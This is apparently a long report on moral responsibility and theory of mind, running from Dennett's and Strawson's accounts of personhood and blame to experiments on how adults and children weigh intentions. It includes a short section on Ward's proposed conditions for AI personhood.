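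The woman's gasp on the train is like the spots, a natural sign that something hurts. If her glare is deliberate, it is more like the wave. Grice says that a deliberate frown conveys displeasure only if the onlooker takes it as intended to do so. He also requires that recognising the intention give the audience a reason to respond, not merely cause a response. If someone blushes helplessly whenever he hears a grunt that he knows is meant to make him blush, Grice denies that the grunt means anything. A demand likewise has to give the man a reason to move, and he can't take it as a demand unless he sees that she is making one. But Grice's definition does not include the authority that Darwall thought essential, since a mugger who points at a wallet satisfies it as well as the policeman does.

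One objection is that nobody has such complicated thoughts. A man who rings home to say he will miss supper would deny that he intended his wife to recognise his intention to inform her. Dennett replies that the man has these intentions unconsciously, as part of the pattern that makes the call an act of communication, and Grice too denies that conversation is full of elaborate mental events. But two-year-olds ask for things and refuse them well before most children can pass the Sally-Anne task. If they have Grice's intentions, they must have them in the undemanding sense in which the bird intends to deceive the fox. This preserves the link between language and reciprocity, but it makes the ability to talk weak evidence of how well a speaker understands other minds.

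Dennett applied the same test to the computers of his day. A programmer who wrote in Fortran got results whether or not the machine recognised what she intended, so Dennett concluded that people did not yet communicate with computers in Grice's sense, though he did not rule it out for later machines. Howard Friedman, whom he credits in a footnote, pointed out that some compilers, the programs that translate code for the machine, already inserted missing parentheses and so diagnosed the programmer's intentions, if only about syntax.

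### Asking oneself for reasons

Self-consciousness comes last because, for Dennett, it consists in treating oneself as one would treat another person in conversation. He reaches this view by considering a gap in John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls derives his principles from what rational, self-interested parties would agree to. Such parties need beliefs about each other's beliefs and desires, but Dennett thinks they need no special kind of consciousness. The derivation provides a standard of conduct but does not explain when people may hold someone responsible for falling short of it.

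Part of the explanation comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). According to Speaks's *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (2004), she holds that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. In this sense, "Why?" is a request for the agent's reasons, as in "Why did he leave the lecture?", and not for a cause, as in "Why did the lights go out?" The question does not apply if the agent was unaware of the action. When the woman asks why the man is standing on her foot, he can reject the question by saying he didn't know he was. Dennett adds that he may still be responsible for something he ought to have noticed.

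Dennett cares about this question because people can argue someone into or out of a course of action only if that person can give and consider reasons. Dennett holds that people are not responsible in a matter where they cannot listen to reason. This is why accountability requires both language and awareness of one's own acts.

The weak point in Dennett's argument is his assumption that agents are in a privileged position to give their reasons. Speaks objects that self-deceived people act intentionally without knowing why. Carruthers describes shoppers who chose between identical pairs of stockings and were sincerely wrong about why they chose as they did. Dennett's argument still holds if accountability requires only that a person can offer reasons and revise them. A shopper who is told that the pairs are identical can understand this and revise her explanation.

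Harry Frankfurt introduced the idea of a second-order volition, which a person has when he wants a particular desire to move him to act. Someone who wants to feel a craving for heroin just to know what it is like, but hopes never to act on it, has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition. An addict who wants to act on his desire to abstain has a second-order volition, even if he fails every time. Frankfurt calls a being that has desires but no second-order volitions a wanton, and he includes small children and all nonhuman animals in this class.

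Dennett asks why these states in particular should matter, since even the bird has second-order states of some kind. He answers that someone who tries to change his own desires has to reason with himself, or threaten or bribe himself, much as he would another person. First he has to ask himself what he really wants. Taking a pill to alter a desire doesn't count, because the pill works without any appeal to reason. Dennett allowed that the bird and the man who rings home could have their intentions without thinking about them, but he holds that this dialogue with oneself must be conscious.

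A man can apologize to a woman he doesn't know on a train without having Frankfurt's capacity. He would need it if she were his wife, he had stamped on her foot in a rage, and she wanted him to promise to work on his temper.

### Why reciprocity is not yet morality

Dennett distinguishes treating others as persons from treating them morally. He thinks some philosophers conflate the two when they sum up reciprocity by saying that to be a person is to treat others as persons. He quotes Thomas Nagel: "extremely hostile behavior toward another is compatible with treating him as a person". He also cites Dwight Van de Vate's observation that a murderer, unlike someone guilty of certain kinds of manslaughter, treats the victim as a person. P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), similarly holds that people who are indignant with an offender still regard him as a member of the moral community.

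Swindlers rely on this sort of understanding. Dennett describes advice to forgers of antique furniture to drill a hole through a finished table in a conspicuous place. The forger expects the buyer to reason that nobody would spoil a table for no purpose, so the hole must have been useful in somebody's home, and the table must therefore be genuine.

Dennett also declines to say that the six conditions are together sufficient for being a person. In his view, the concept of a person is an ideal that human beings only approximate. Nothing would satisfy the conditions if they were applied strictly, and any looser "passing grade" would be arbitrary. He adds that blaming someone is paradoxical. It requires evidence that they knowingly and freely did wrong, but the same evidence counts against their being a person, since persons are by definition rational and just.

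The paradox seems overstated, because people who do wrong fail to act on a reason that they may still be able to recognise. The forger, for example, could understand his victim's complaint. The point about passing grades is harder to dismiss, because it means that no list of abilities, however carefully tested, can settle exactly where accountability begins.

### Too strict and too generous

Wilson (1984), in *Functionalism and Moral Personhood*, argues that Dennett's conditions exclude beings that belong in the moral community and admit others that don't. Infants and comatose patients fail the conditions, yet nobody doubts that infants have a right to care or that people should keep their promises to the dying. Dennett is open to this objection because he includes rights in his moral notion of a person and remarks that people declared insane lose most of theirs. But the examples concern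 only what others owe to infants and the comatose, so although Dennett's conditions are a bad test of who has rights, they could still be conditions of accountability.

Wilson also complains that membership would depend on the observer's goals. A robber who ties a man up is treating him as a physical object, and Wilson infers that the man is no longer a person for the robber while he does so. The best reply is that Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people *can* sometimes predict from beliefs and desires, whether or not anyone is doing so. The tied-up man still fits this definition, since the robber could predict that he will call for help if he isn't gagged. Wilson notices the word "can" and answers that a teddy bear that once served as a confidant would then remain an intentional system for life. But the bear never met the definition, because ascribing beliefs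 to it never helped anyone predict what it would do.

In *On Dennett's Conditions of Personhood*, Fredric Young tries to show that accountability does not require second-order mental states. He imagines Grundy, who takes human beings for hostile machines and sets out to destroy them. Grundy has no beliefs about anyone's beliefs. Young thinks people would still hold him accountable in court, since someone must answer for the crimes and Grundy committed them. Young compares this with strict liability, under which an employer owes damages for an injury the employer never intended.

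This shows that people might penalize Grundy, but not that they could call him to account. Grundy takes the judge for a machine making noises, so he cannot hear a complaint as a complaint, and he doesn't know that he has hurt anyone. Young's other case is Jones, a man so badly injured that he doesn't know other people exist and has only simple wishes, such as to live. Others might, as Young says, praise his courage or blame his selfishness, but they could do so only among themselves.

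Young has a better argument about the word "stance". His television starts working again when it picks up an angry voice, and he can predict this by supposing that the set knows he is angry and is sorry. If successful prediction is enough for having second-order states, then televisions have them, and so does anything else that follows a regular pattern. If the states must instead really be there, there may be no persons at all, because science might one day explain human behaviour mechanically.

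Dennett can answer with Morgan's Canon, a principle of parsimony that he applies within the intentional stance. Once people ascribe mental states to something, they should ascribe the simplest ones that account for its behaviour. A television that knew its owner was angry would respond to an angry letter as well as to a shout. This television responds only to sound, so even "it dislikes loud voices" would be generous. But if a person reads the letter, works out what caused the offence and writes back, no mental state simpler than knowing that the writer is angry would account for the behaviour. Young replies that parsimony would also favour a mechanical account of people over any mental one, and Wilson finds it arbitrary to exempt the intentional stance itself from the principle. Dennett has no conclusive answer, but a mechanical account of the reader's brain would not make it less true that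 she had understood the letter.

### Ward's three conditions for AI

In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) adapts this tradition to artificial systems and reduces it to three necessary conditions. The first is agency, which a system has to the extent that describing it in terms of beliefs and goals is useful. Ward equates this with adapting robustly across many environments in pursuit of coherent goals. Young's television would fail this condition because its supposed remorse depends on a single acoustic effect.

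Ward's second condition combines Dennett's fourth and fifth. An AI person must have higher-order states, such as beliefs about others' beliefs, and be able to use them to communicate in language. Ward cites Grice's third-order intention as the reason for joining the two. The third condition, self-awareness, has four parts:

- Knowledge about itself: the system knows facts about systems of its kind, such as how they are built.
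- Self-location: it knows that certain facts apply to *it*. A system might know that assistants of a certain type should send users regular updates, but send none because it doesn't realise that it is one.
- Introspection: it can learn about itself from its own internal states and not only from its training data or the text in front of it.
- Self-reflection: it can evaluate its own goals and bring itself to change them, which is the capacity that Frankfurt and Dennett describe.

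Ward compared these conditions with the language models of early 2025 and found the evidence "surprisingly inconclusive". Models did well on some theory of mind tests, but their performance was sensitive to how the questions were phrased. They also showed some evidence of self-location and introspection. Ward knew of no test for self-reflection, the last condition in Dennett's chain.

Ward also doubts that the three conditions are sufficient, partly because of a problem Dennett did not have to consider. Many copies of one model can run at the same time, and developers can slightly retrain one copy without changing the others. Ward finds no clear answer to which of these would be the person if the model met all three conditions. Someone with a complaint about what one copy did would need to know whether another copy could apologise for it.

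## Whether being blameable requires understanding the one who blames

Dennett asked what a wrongdoer must be able to do, and concluded that people are not responsible in a matter where they cannot listen to reason. P. F. Strawson and the philosophers who followed him started with the victim, and asked what she must assume about a person in order to resent him. Their answers test the first two steps of the argument, that taking part in a moral community means answering claims and that answering them requires understanding how things are for the claimant. If a person can deserve blame without being able to understand a complaint, those steps describe only part of responsibility.

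Suppose Tom promises to drive his neighbour Ruth to hospital for an eye operation. He doesn't turn up, she misses the operation, and the next free date is eight months away. Making the promise already required some theory of mind, because Tom had to understand that Ruth would rely on him. A parrot that has learnt to say "I promise" hasn't promised anything. But Tom might understand that Ruth would rely on him and still be unable to see why she has a complaint. Philosophers disagree about whether he would then be blameable.

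### Excuses and exemptions

*Freedom and Resentment* starts from the observation that people care a great deal about the attitudes behind what others do to them. If someone treads on Strawson's hand, it may hurt just as much whether they did it by accident or out of contempt, but the contempt arouses a resentment that the accident does not. Resentment rests on a demand that others show us some goodwill, or at least not disregard us. Ruth has lost eight months regardless of what kept Tom at home, but whether she resents him depends on the reason.

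Strawson sorts the pleas that might calm her into two groups. The first group is excuses. For example, Tom may have been in a crash on the way, or the hospital may have given him the wrong day. Excuses show that he didn't disregard her, but he is still someone she could resent on another occasion. Pleas in the second group, which philosophers now call exemptions, change how she sees Tom himself. He may be only six, or have a delusion that the hospital murders its patients.

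People tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards an exempt person. They see him as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. They can still fear him, pity him or love him in some ways, but they can't resent him, forgive him or feel grateful to him. Strawson writes that you may talk and even negotiate with him, but "you cannot reason with him". People can also take this attitude towards ordinary adults for a while, as a refuge from the strain of dealing with them. Ruth might decide to think of Tom as a faulty alarm clock, but this wouldn't make him exempt.

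Strawson says more about how people treat the exempt than about what the exempt lack. His examples include young children, people with severe delusions, people whose behaviour makes sense only in terms of unconscious purposes, and people incapable of guilt or a sense of obligation. Only the last example comes close to naming a missing ability. Strawson thinks guilt belongs with resentment on one's own behalf and indignation on behalf of others, and he can barely imagine anyone who had one of these fully developed with no trace of the rest. Children are in between the exempt and the blameable. Parents rehearse blame with them, and the rehearsals gradually turn into real blame.

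Strawson rejects the simpler view that certain people are exempt because blaming them does no good, since he considers this the wrong sort of basis for blame. Someone who justifies blame only by its effects on behaviour has already taken the objective attitude towards everybody. Effectiveness is also a poor test of who is blameable, because scolding may work quite well on a dog.

### Blame as moral address

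Gary Watson offered a better explanation in "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987). He proposed that the reactive attitudes are incipient forms of communication. In resenting Tom, Ruth addresses a demand to him, which makes sense only if he can understand it. On this view, a small child is exempt, even if scolding changes what he does, because he can't yet understand what people are demanding of him.

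Macnamara, in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, sets out the form that this argument takes in Watson, Darwall and David Shoemaker:

1. A morally responsible agent is someone who is eligible for blame.
2. Blame consists of reactive attitudes such as resentment, and these address the wrongdoer.
3. So a responsible agent must be eligible to be addressed in this way.
4. That requires the abilities needed to give the response that blame seeks.
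5. Blame seeks a sincere acknowledgement of fault, typically guilt that leads to an apology and amends.
6. Only someone who can appreciate moral considerations can give this response.
7. So only someone who can appreciate moral considerations is a morally responsible agent.

To address someone is to seek a response from that person in particular, whereas a radio announcement is for anyone who hears it. Macnamara compares blame to a parent's demand that her children clean their rooms. If their grandmother overhears and cleans the rooms herself, the parent hasn't received the response she sought. Ruth's sister might likewise be appalled by what happened and offer to drive her next time, but Ruth would still want a response from Tom.

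According to Darwall, Ruth wants Tom to acknowledge that he wronged her and to take responsibility for it, which is different from wanting revenge. Her demand, like that of the woman on the train, presupposes that she has the authority to make it and that he is competent to hold himself to it. A threat presupposes much less. If Ruth threatens to tell the whole street unless Tom pays for a taxi, he needs only to foresee that he would dislike the gossip. He could pay without accepting that he owed her anything.

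The argument's conclusion is about moral competence, and it is connected to theory of mind by what Tom has to understand in order to respond to Ruth. He has to recognise her words as a demand, which on Grice's account of communication means recognising her intention. He also has to understand her complaint, which is that she relied on him and he left her sitting in the hall with her coat on. If he can't, his apology is only empty words. This supports the second step of the argument, though how much insight Tom needs depends on the complaint. If he had scratched her car, he could understand her complaint while knowing far less about her.

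### Whether silent resentment addresses anyone

T. M. Scanlon objects that blame is a private state of mind, which Ruth may never express to Tom. Macnamara answers that a message can exist before anyone sends it, as a "No Trespassing" sign does while it is still in the garage. She argues that resentment has the function of producing guilt in wrongdoers, in the same sense that hearts have the function of pumping blood. In the past, resentment often produced guilt, which led people to repair their relationships. This kept together the communities in which children learn to care about moral values, and people who care about those values feel resentment in their turn.

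The evidence for this history is thin. Psychologists have found that fearful faces make onlookers afraid and distressed faces often arouse sympathy, but Macnamara concedes that she has no comparable findings on resentful faces and guilt. She relies instead on everyday experience, in which resentment sometimes produces guilt and sometimes more resentment.

People also blame without seeking anything from the wrongdoer. They still blame slaveholders who died long ago, as Angela Smith points out, and a protester may speak out to affirm her own standing without hoping to convert anyone. Macnamara replies that things keep their function when people use them for something else. A stapler that holds a door open is still for fastening paper, but it also makes a good doorstop. Similarly, resentment might have the function of producing guilt and still be a fitting response to someone who can't feel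 guilt.

### Shoemaker on the boundaries of the moral community

Shoemaker (2007), in *Moral Address, Moral Responsibility, and the Boundaries of the Moral Community*, tries to say exactly what a person needs in order to hear a complaint as a complaint. He begins with a standard theory on which members of the moral community can grasp moral reasons and control their behaviour in the light of them. He then revises the theory by considering people at the edges of the community. In outline, the argument is:

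1. Members of the moral community can exchange moral reasons with one another, and the reactive attitudes express these reasons.
2. A person who is incapable of caring about anyone else can't be moved by such reasons, so he is not a member.
3. A "moral fetishist" keeps to moral rules but doesn't recognise the authority of the people who make moral demands. He is not a member either.
4. So the relevant reasons are second-personal. They are demands that people make, and they matter because the people matter.
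5. To be moved by a demand of this kind, one must care about the person who makes it, so that one's own feelings rise and fall with her fortunes.
6. To recognise the demand, one must be capable of "identifying empathy", which means feeling what the other person feels in the way she feels it.
7. So the members are those who can recognise second-personal reasons through identifying empathy and be moved by them because they care about their source.

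The fetishist in (3) resembles Darwall's man who never treads on anyone's foot but thinks he is accountable to no one. If Tom kept all his promises with this attitude, Ruth would get to hospital on time, but she could not get him to see a broken promise as something he had done to her.

Packard (2023), in *Marginal Agents*, explains that Shoemaker does not require people to arrive at identifying empathy in any particular way. Someone who can't read strangers' feelings directly may develop it by caring about them, or by treating their demands as he would treat those of someone he knows well. This lets Shoemaker include many autistic people and people with mild intellectual disabilities in the moral community.

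Shoemaker's account requires more feeling and less insight than the second step of the report's main argument. Tom may learn what Ruth's situation is like for her by asking her, but he must then be able to share her feelings. Shoemaker thinks this is necessary because he regards blame as an invitation to feel what the victim feels, as well as a demand. But suppose Tom has never been able to share anyone's feelings. He believes Ruth when she tells him how long she waited, feels guilty that he broke his word, and drives her to the next appointment. He seems to have answered her complaint. Macnamara notes that defenders of the argument from address agree that blame calls for guilt, and guilt is a feeling about one's own conduct.

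Packard considers the objection that Shoemaker's boundary for the moral community will convince only people who already agree with him about who is inside it. Packard replies that Shoemaker is only trying to make a theory fit people's intuitions more accurately. If Packard is right, the theory gives little guidance about beings, such as artificial agents, on which people have no settled intuitions.

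### Three kinds of responsibility

Shoemaker later divided responsibility into three kinds, which allows a person to be responsible in one way and not in another. Talbert (2016), in *Responsibility from the Margins*, reviews the 2015 book of the same title in which Shoemaker develops this view. Applied to Tom, the division looks like this:

| Kind | What others assess | Typical responses | What the agent needs | What Ruth might say |
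|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Admiration, disdain | Cares or commitments of his own | "He's a selfish man." |
| Answerability | Judgement | Approval, disapproval | Ability to weigh reasons for and against | "Why did you watch the match instead of coming?" |
| Accountability | Regard for others | Gratitude, anger | Ability to take up another's perspective, with some form of empathy | "Do you realise what you did to me?" |

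Only accountability requires perspective-taking in every case. Shoemaker argues that when we angrily hold a wrongdoer accountable, we demand that he take up the victim's point of view, so the anger makes sense only if he can. Shoemaker's notion of empathy is now broader than it was in 2007. Tom needs only to feel what Ruth feels or to see what matters to her as a possible reason for him.

Answerability only sometimes requires understanding another person's perspective. Tom can't compare going with staying at home unless he can see Ruth's need as a reason to go. But if he had bought himself the wrong boiler, he could answer for that choice without considering anyone else's perspective.

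A person can be responsible for an act in one of these three ways but not another. If Tom stayed at home on a whim, Ruth might justly be angry at his disregard for her, though the whim revealed nothing lasting about his character. Shoemaker also suggests that some autistic people may be answerable without being accountable, a claim that depends on clinical evidence about what they find difficult.

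Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, rejects this division and defends a single notion of responsibility. In her view, a person is responsible for something if it reflects his judgement in a way that makes it appropriate, in principle, to ask him to justify it. Ruth's three remarks would then be different ways of raising the same question with Tom. If Smith is right, perspective-taking can't be the special requirement of one kind of responsibility, because responsibility doesn't divide into kinds. If Shoemaker is right, it is a requirement of accountability, the kind closest to making and answering claims.

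### Zimmerman's last woman on earth

In *Moral Responsibility and the Moral Community*, Michael Zimmerman (2016) denies that responsibility is essentially a matter between people. He examines the slogan that there can be no moral responsibility without a moral community, and finds no reading on which it expresses a significant truth. He rejects some philosophers' view that being responsible consists in being answerable to others, because people deserve credit for good deeds that nobody would ask them to justify. A man can also be to blame for mistreating his dog, even though the dog can't call on him to answer for it.

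Others say that to be responsible is to be an appropriate target of someone else's reactive attitudes. Zimmerman imagines a woman, Martha, who murders everyone else on earth. Nobody is left to resent her, but it would be grotesque to conclude that she has escaped responsibility. He also thinks it conceivable that a castaway who had never belonged to any community could somehow develop the abilities of a responsible agent and be to blame for beating his dog. Mead would have denied that such a person could have a self.

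If Ruth died on Tuesday afternoon and nobody else knew about the promise, Tom would never hear a complaint. On Zimmerman's view, this would make no difference to whether Tom is to blame.

A defender of the slogan can say that Tom is responsible if it *would* be appropriate for a suitably placed person to resent him. Zimmerman replies that this makes responsibility interpersonal only in an empty sense. Under certain conditions it would be appropriate for people to climb a tree, but that doesn't make trees essentially personal. De Mesel (2017), in *Is Moral Responsibility Essentially Interpersonal?*, answers that "interpersonal" refers to relationships or communication between people, not to everything whose definition mentions more than one person. Resentment is tied to such relationships and communication in a way that climbing trees is not.

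De Mesel seems to be right about the word. Even so, Zimmerman's cases show only that someone can be responsible when nobody actually makes a claim, not that someone could be responsible without being able to understand one. Nothing in the story suggests that Martha lacked this ability, and Zimmerman grants the castaway whatever abilities responsibility requires. If the castaway's fault is cruelty, he must at least know that the dog is in pain. The first step of the argument can therefore hold if it concerns what members of a moral community are able to do, even when they are alone.

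Zimmerman raises another difficulty. It may be appropriate to resent Tom because he is responsible, rather than his being responsible because it is appropriate to resent him. *It's (almost) all about desert* lists a similar question among the main divisions in the field, namely whether responses such as blame are evidence of what responsibility is or constitute it. If they are only evidence, the argument from address is weaker. Tom's inability to understand a demand would show that making it is useless, but he might still deserve blame.

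### Contempt without understanding

Attributionists hold that a person is open to blame for conduct that expresses his own judgements about what counts as a reason, even if he could never grasp what is wrong with those judgements. In *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, Talbert (2021) defends this view against the philosopher Dana Nelkin.

Philosophers disagree about whether we can blame an idealised psychopath, who is generally rational but can't see another person's interests as reasons in themselves. Suppose Tom, who is like this, knows that Ruth is waiting but judges that her waiting is no reason to leave the sofa. Talbert, Scanlon and Smith think that Ruth can appropriately resent him. Watson thinks that a psychopath can really be cruel, but that nobody can intelligibly hold him to a moral demand, because he is incapable of mutual recognition. Nelkin denies that such a psychopath is even cruel.

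Nelkin distinguishes disrespecting people from failing to respect them. She uses Watson's example of Psychlops, a creature whose only practical judgements concern what is tasty and how to get it. When Psychlops eats a man, it gives no weight to his life, but it is too simple to be malicious. Nelkin doubts that a psychopath shows any more ill will than Psychlops does. She also imagines a man who enjoys giving other people pleasure but does nothing for their sake. If he isn't kind, she argues, then someone who enjoys hurting people but has no grasp of their moral standing isn't cruel.

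Talbert replies that psychopaths are much more like ordinary people than like Psychlops. They deliberate, live among neighbours and colleagues, and can oppose a person's aims precisely because the aims are that person's. Talbert also thinks the man who enjoys pleasing others deserves something close to gratitude, since people still appreciate a stranger's help when he says truthfully that it was a pleasure.

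Talbert also compares two people who knowingly injure someone to get what they want, without asking whether this is justified. One of them could have seen that it was wrong, while the other is a psychopath and could not. Nelkin wants to say that the first shows a worse kind of indifference, which involves being aware of a moral fact and not caring. But the first person wasn't aware of it, because he never considered the question. If blame required actual awareness, many ordinary wrongdoers would be exempt. If an unused ability to see the wrong is enough, Talbert doesn't see why that ability should make so much difference.

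An ability can sometimes affect blame even when it goes unused. If an alarm sounds in a hospital ward, a nurse who fails to notice it may be at fault, while a deaf patient is not. People can reasonably expect the nurse to listen, just as Ruth can expect an ordinary neighbour to think of her. Talbert could answer that the patient made no judgement about the alarm, whereas Tom knew that Ruth was waiting and dismissed the fact. This is a good answer about contempt, but Tom is still no better able to respond to Ruth.

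Talbert also argues that even if resentment, strictly speaking, includes the thought that its target could have understood, a closely related emotion may not. That emotion would respond only to the fact that a rational agent had deliberately and unjustifiably acted against one's interests. In his review of Shoemaker's book, Talbert points out that people are angry with the dead and with committed Mafiosi without expecting them to acknowledge anything. Shoemaker can reply that the Mafioso may have a dormant capacity for empathy and that the dead once had one. But he could hardly deny that Ruth can be angry with Tom, think him callous and never trust him again. They still disagree about whether she can also demand that he recognise what he did to her, and Talbert's argument gives her no way to make him understand that demand.

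According to attributionism, then, Tom need not be able to understand Ruth's blame, but he must still understand something about her, because he can't treat her waiting with contempt unless he knows that she is waiting and that it matters to her. If he had no idea that she wanted or expected anything, he would be closer to Psychlops. If Talbert is right, others can appropriately blame some agents who can't answer for what they did, so some moral agents are outside the moral community.

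### What people owe to those they exempt

People who are exempt from blame are still moral patients, as a baby is. If Ruth promises her brother, who has advanced dementia, a trip to the sea and then doesn't bother to take him, she wrongs him even though he won't remember the promise.

Packard contrasts Shoemaker's account of who is responsible with Agnieszka Jaworska's account of whose concerns deserve special respect, which she bases on the capacity to care about things. One of Jaworska's examples is Mrs Rogoff, a woman with dementia who had been an excellent cook and was still proud of it. She became upset when her housekeeper took over the cooking, so the housekeeper found small kitchen tasks for her. The reason for giving her these tasks does not depend on whether she could answer a complaint. A man incapable of caring in Jaworska's sense would still be owed something, since he could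 suffer.

Exempting people can also harm them. Shoemaker (2022), in *Disordered, Disabled, Disregarded, Dismissed*, argues that it cuts them off from friendship and love, and from the recognition people give one another when they demand regard and expect others to demand it in return. He cites Jonathan Glover's conversations with violent patients at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital in England. Many of them described childhoods full of abuse, humiliation and disrespect. Their recollections give some reason to worry that denying people recognition makes them less able to give it, though they can't show what caused the patients' disorders.

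Shoemaker adds that most exemptions cover only part of a person's life. A friend with depression may be unable to keep a promise to come out on Friday and still owe an apology for a cruel remark. In *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency*, Behdadi goes further, arguing that there is some reason to ascribe a degree of moral agency to every moral patient. This might protect people whom others have dismissed too quickly. But it can't be a reason to make demands that someone is unable to understand, and Ruth would not be doing her brother a kindness by resenting him for forgetting her birthday.

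## How moral judgement uses other people's beliefs and intentions

Strawson's account of resentment assumes that people care about what a wrongdoer meant as well as what he did. Psychologists have tested how far this is true, and whether people need theory of mind to judge one another this way. Their results bear on the second step of the argument, that answering a claim requires understanding the claimant's situation and how she will react. The man on the train says "I hadn't seen you" because he expects the woman to care about what he knew. If she cared only about her foot, he could answer her by moving his own, whatever she believed about him.

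### Powder in a colleague's coffee

The standard experiment varies what a person believes separately from what she causes. The psychologist Liane Young (2011), in *How We Read People’s Moral Minds*, gives the example of Grace, who is touring a chemical factory and spoons some powder into a colleague's coffee. The powder is either sugar or poison, and Grace believes either that it is sugar or that it is poison. This gives four cases:

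| | The powder is sugar and the colleague is fine | The powder is poison and the colleague dies |
|---|---|---|
| Grace believes it is sugar | Neutral act | Accident |
| Grace believes it is poison | Failed attempt | Intended harm |

In the accident and the failed attempt, Grace's belief is false because the container has the wrong label. To judge her by her belief, people have to separate it from what they know about the powder, much as a child has to separate Sally's belief from the marble's actual location. Most participants did this. They thought Grace had done something seriously wrong in the failed attempt, even though her colleague only drank sweet coffee, and tended to be lenient about the accident that killed her colleague.

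People who judge accidental harm more leniently than intended harm may still consider it far from innocent. In *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 54 students rated stories of this kind from 1 (permissible) to 10 (forbidden). Before any brain stimulation, their average ratings were about 2.2 for neutral acts, 6.6 for accidents, 7.9 for failed attempts and 9.6 for intended harm.

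Liane Young and her colleagues suspected that such ratings partly reflect blame for the mistake itself, not just for bad luck. They added a case in which Grace mistakes poison for sugar but her colleague forgets to drink the coffee. Participants judged this Grace more like the one whose colleague died than the one who was right about the sugar, and they thought her false belief was somewhat unjustified. So people may blame someone for an accident partly because they think she should have known better, which is still a judgement about her mind. The woman on the train might accept that the man hadn't seen her but still say he should have looked.

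How much the outcome matters also depends on whether people are judging wrongness or deciding on punishment. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, describe two nannies who each leave an infant in a locked car on a hot day while they buy groceries. The vents happen to stay open in the first car and the infant survives, but they close in the second and the infant dies. Adults tend to think both nannies acted equally wrongly but would punish the second one much more.

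### Disrupting a brain region that responds to beliefs

Brain scans suggest where people process information about beliefs. The right temporoparietal junction, a patch of cortex above and behind the right ear, responds more when people read about what Grace believed than when they read about what happened. Liane Young reports that people with a weak response there tended to blame Grace more for the accident. But a scan can't show whether this activity affects the judgement.

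In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) temporarily disrupted this brain region with a magnetic field that induces a current in the brain. In the first experiment, each participant had two 25-minute stimulation sessions ten days apart, one aimed at the region and one at a nearby control area, and judged two dozen stories immediately after each. In the second, new participants received half-second bursts as they made each judgement. In both experiments, disrupting the region led people to rely less on beliefs and intentions, while stimulating the control area made no difference. The clearest change was in their judgements of failed attempts to cause harm, which they found more permissible but still worse than accidents.

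These experiments had only eight and twelve participants, according to Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation*, and later results are inconsistent. *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* (Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues, 2016) reviews studies that used a weak electrical current to raise or lower activity in the region. In one, raising activity made accidents seem more permissible, but lowering it had no effect. Ye and colleagues found that lowering activity on the right while raising it on the left reduced the average rating of failed attempts from 8.9 to 7.9. However, that group had started about a point above the sham-stimulation group, so some of the fall may be a return to normal after an unusually high start. In their own experiments, Leloup and colleagues found that a lower inhibiting current made judgements of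 accidents slightly harsher, while a higher one made them more lenient. They suggest that the region may have several functions, including taking account of circumstances that reduce a person's responsibility.

More recent work supports a link between the region and intentions. *Rapid rTPJ-driven cortical interactions encode malicious intentions during implicit moral evaluation* (2026) reports on 66 adults who watched clips of people causing harm on purpose or by accident. When the harm was deliberate, a magnetic pulse to the region produced a stronger response at the front of the brain within 20 to 65 milliseconds. People with stronger responses also judged more harshly.

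This evidence makes it likely that adults use theory of mind when they blame. They might still be able to blame without it, since participants with a disrupted brain region kept making moral judgements and could still tell an attempt from an accident. For step (2), the evidence gives the man on the train good reason to expect the woman's reaction to depend partly on what she thinks he intended.

A person may also recognise a harmful intention without condemning it. Liane Young and her colleagues tested nine patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that is involved in emotion. All nine judged failed attempts to harm someone as less wrong than accidental harm. Young suggests that such patients may be unable to respond emotionally to what another person had in mind. If so, they could understand that Grace meant to poison her colleague without being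 much troubled by it.

### How children come to weigh intentions

Children can also recognise an intention without giving it much weight. In 1932, the psychologist Jean Piaget reported that young children thought it worse to make a large ink stain by accident than a very small one on purpose, while older children thought the opposite. According to *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, Piaget found that children could not prioritise intentions until the age of seven or nine, but later researchers found that children of three to five can tell deliberate from accidental harm if the story makes the person's state of mind obvious. *Preschoolers Focus on Others’ Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments* used puppet shows and found that three- and four-year-olds based their judgements about niceness and punishment on what the puppets were trying to do.

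By age five, children can infer some intentions from facial expressions. Proft, Waddington and Koymen (2025) showed five-year-olds a wrongdoer who was smiling, looked shocked or had a blank face. In the first of three studies, pairs of children concluded that the smiling wrongdoer had acted deliberately and the shocked one by accident. When the face was blank, their answers were no better than chance.

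Someone who throws away a valuable object because she thinks it is rubbish is harder to excuse than someone who trips and breaks a vase. Proft and Rakoczy (2018) point out that excusing the first person takes an extra step of reasoning, because she acted intentionally even though she did not intend the result, whereas the person who tripped did not mean to do anything to the vase.

Killen, Mulvey and colleagues tested whether children need to understand false beliefs to excuse a mistake in *The Accidental Transgressor* (2011). They gave 162 children, aged 3.5, 5.5 or 7.5, a false-belief task and a story about a well-meaning boy who does harm because he believes something false. Children who failed the task were more likely to think he had bad intentions. In a second experiment, with 46 children, those who failed the task were also more willing to punish him.

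This is the most direct evidence that theory of mind affects who gets blamed. A child who can't grasp that the boy was mistaken won't understand "I thought it was rubbish" as an excuse. But as *Priming Children's Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training* notes, the false-belief task also draws on executive function, which includes the ability to hold back an obvious answer. A child who is good at that might both pass the task and find it easier to ignore the damage when judging the boy.

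Cushman and colleagues argue that children's moral concepts change too. They told stories to 293 children aged four to eight at a science museum in Boston. For example, Jack throws a ball at the box where it belongs but breaks his mother's mirror, while Cliff throws a ball at the mirror but it lands in the box. After each story, the children said whether the boy was naughty and whether he should be punished. Across that age range, condemnation of accidents fell by about 40 percentage points, and condemnation of failed attempts rose by about 20.

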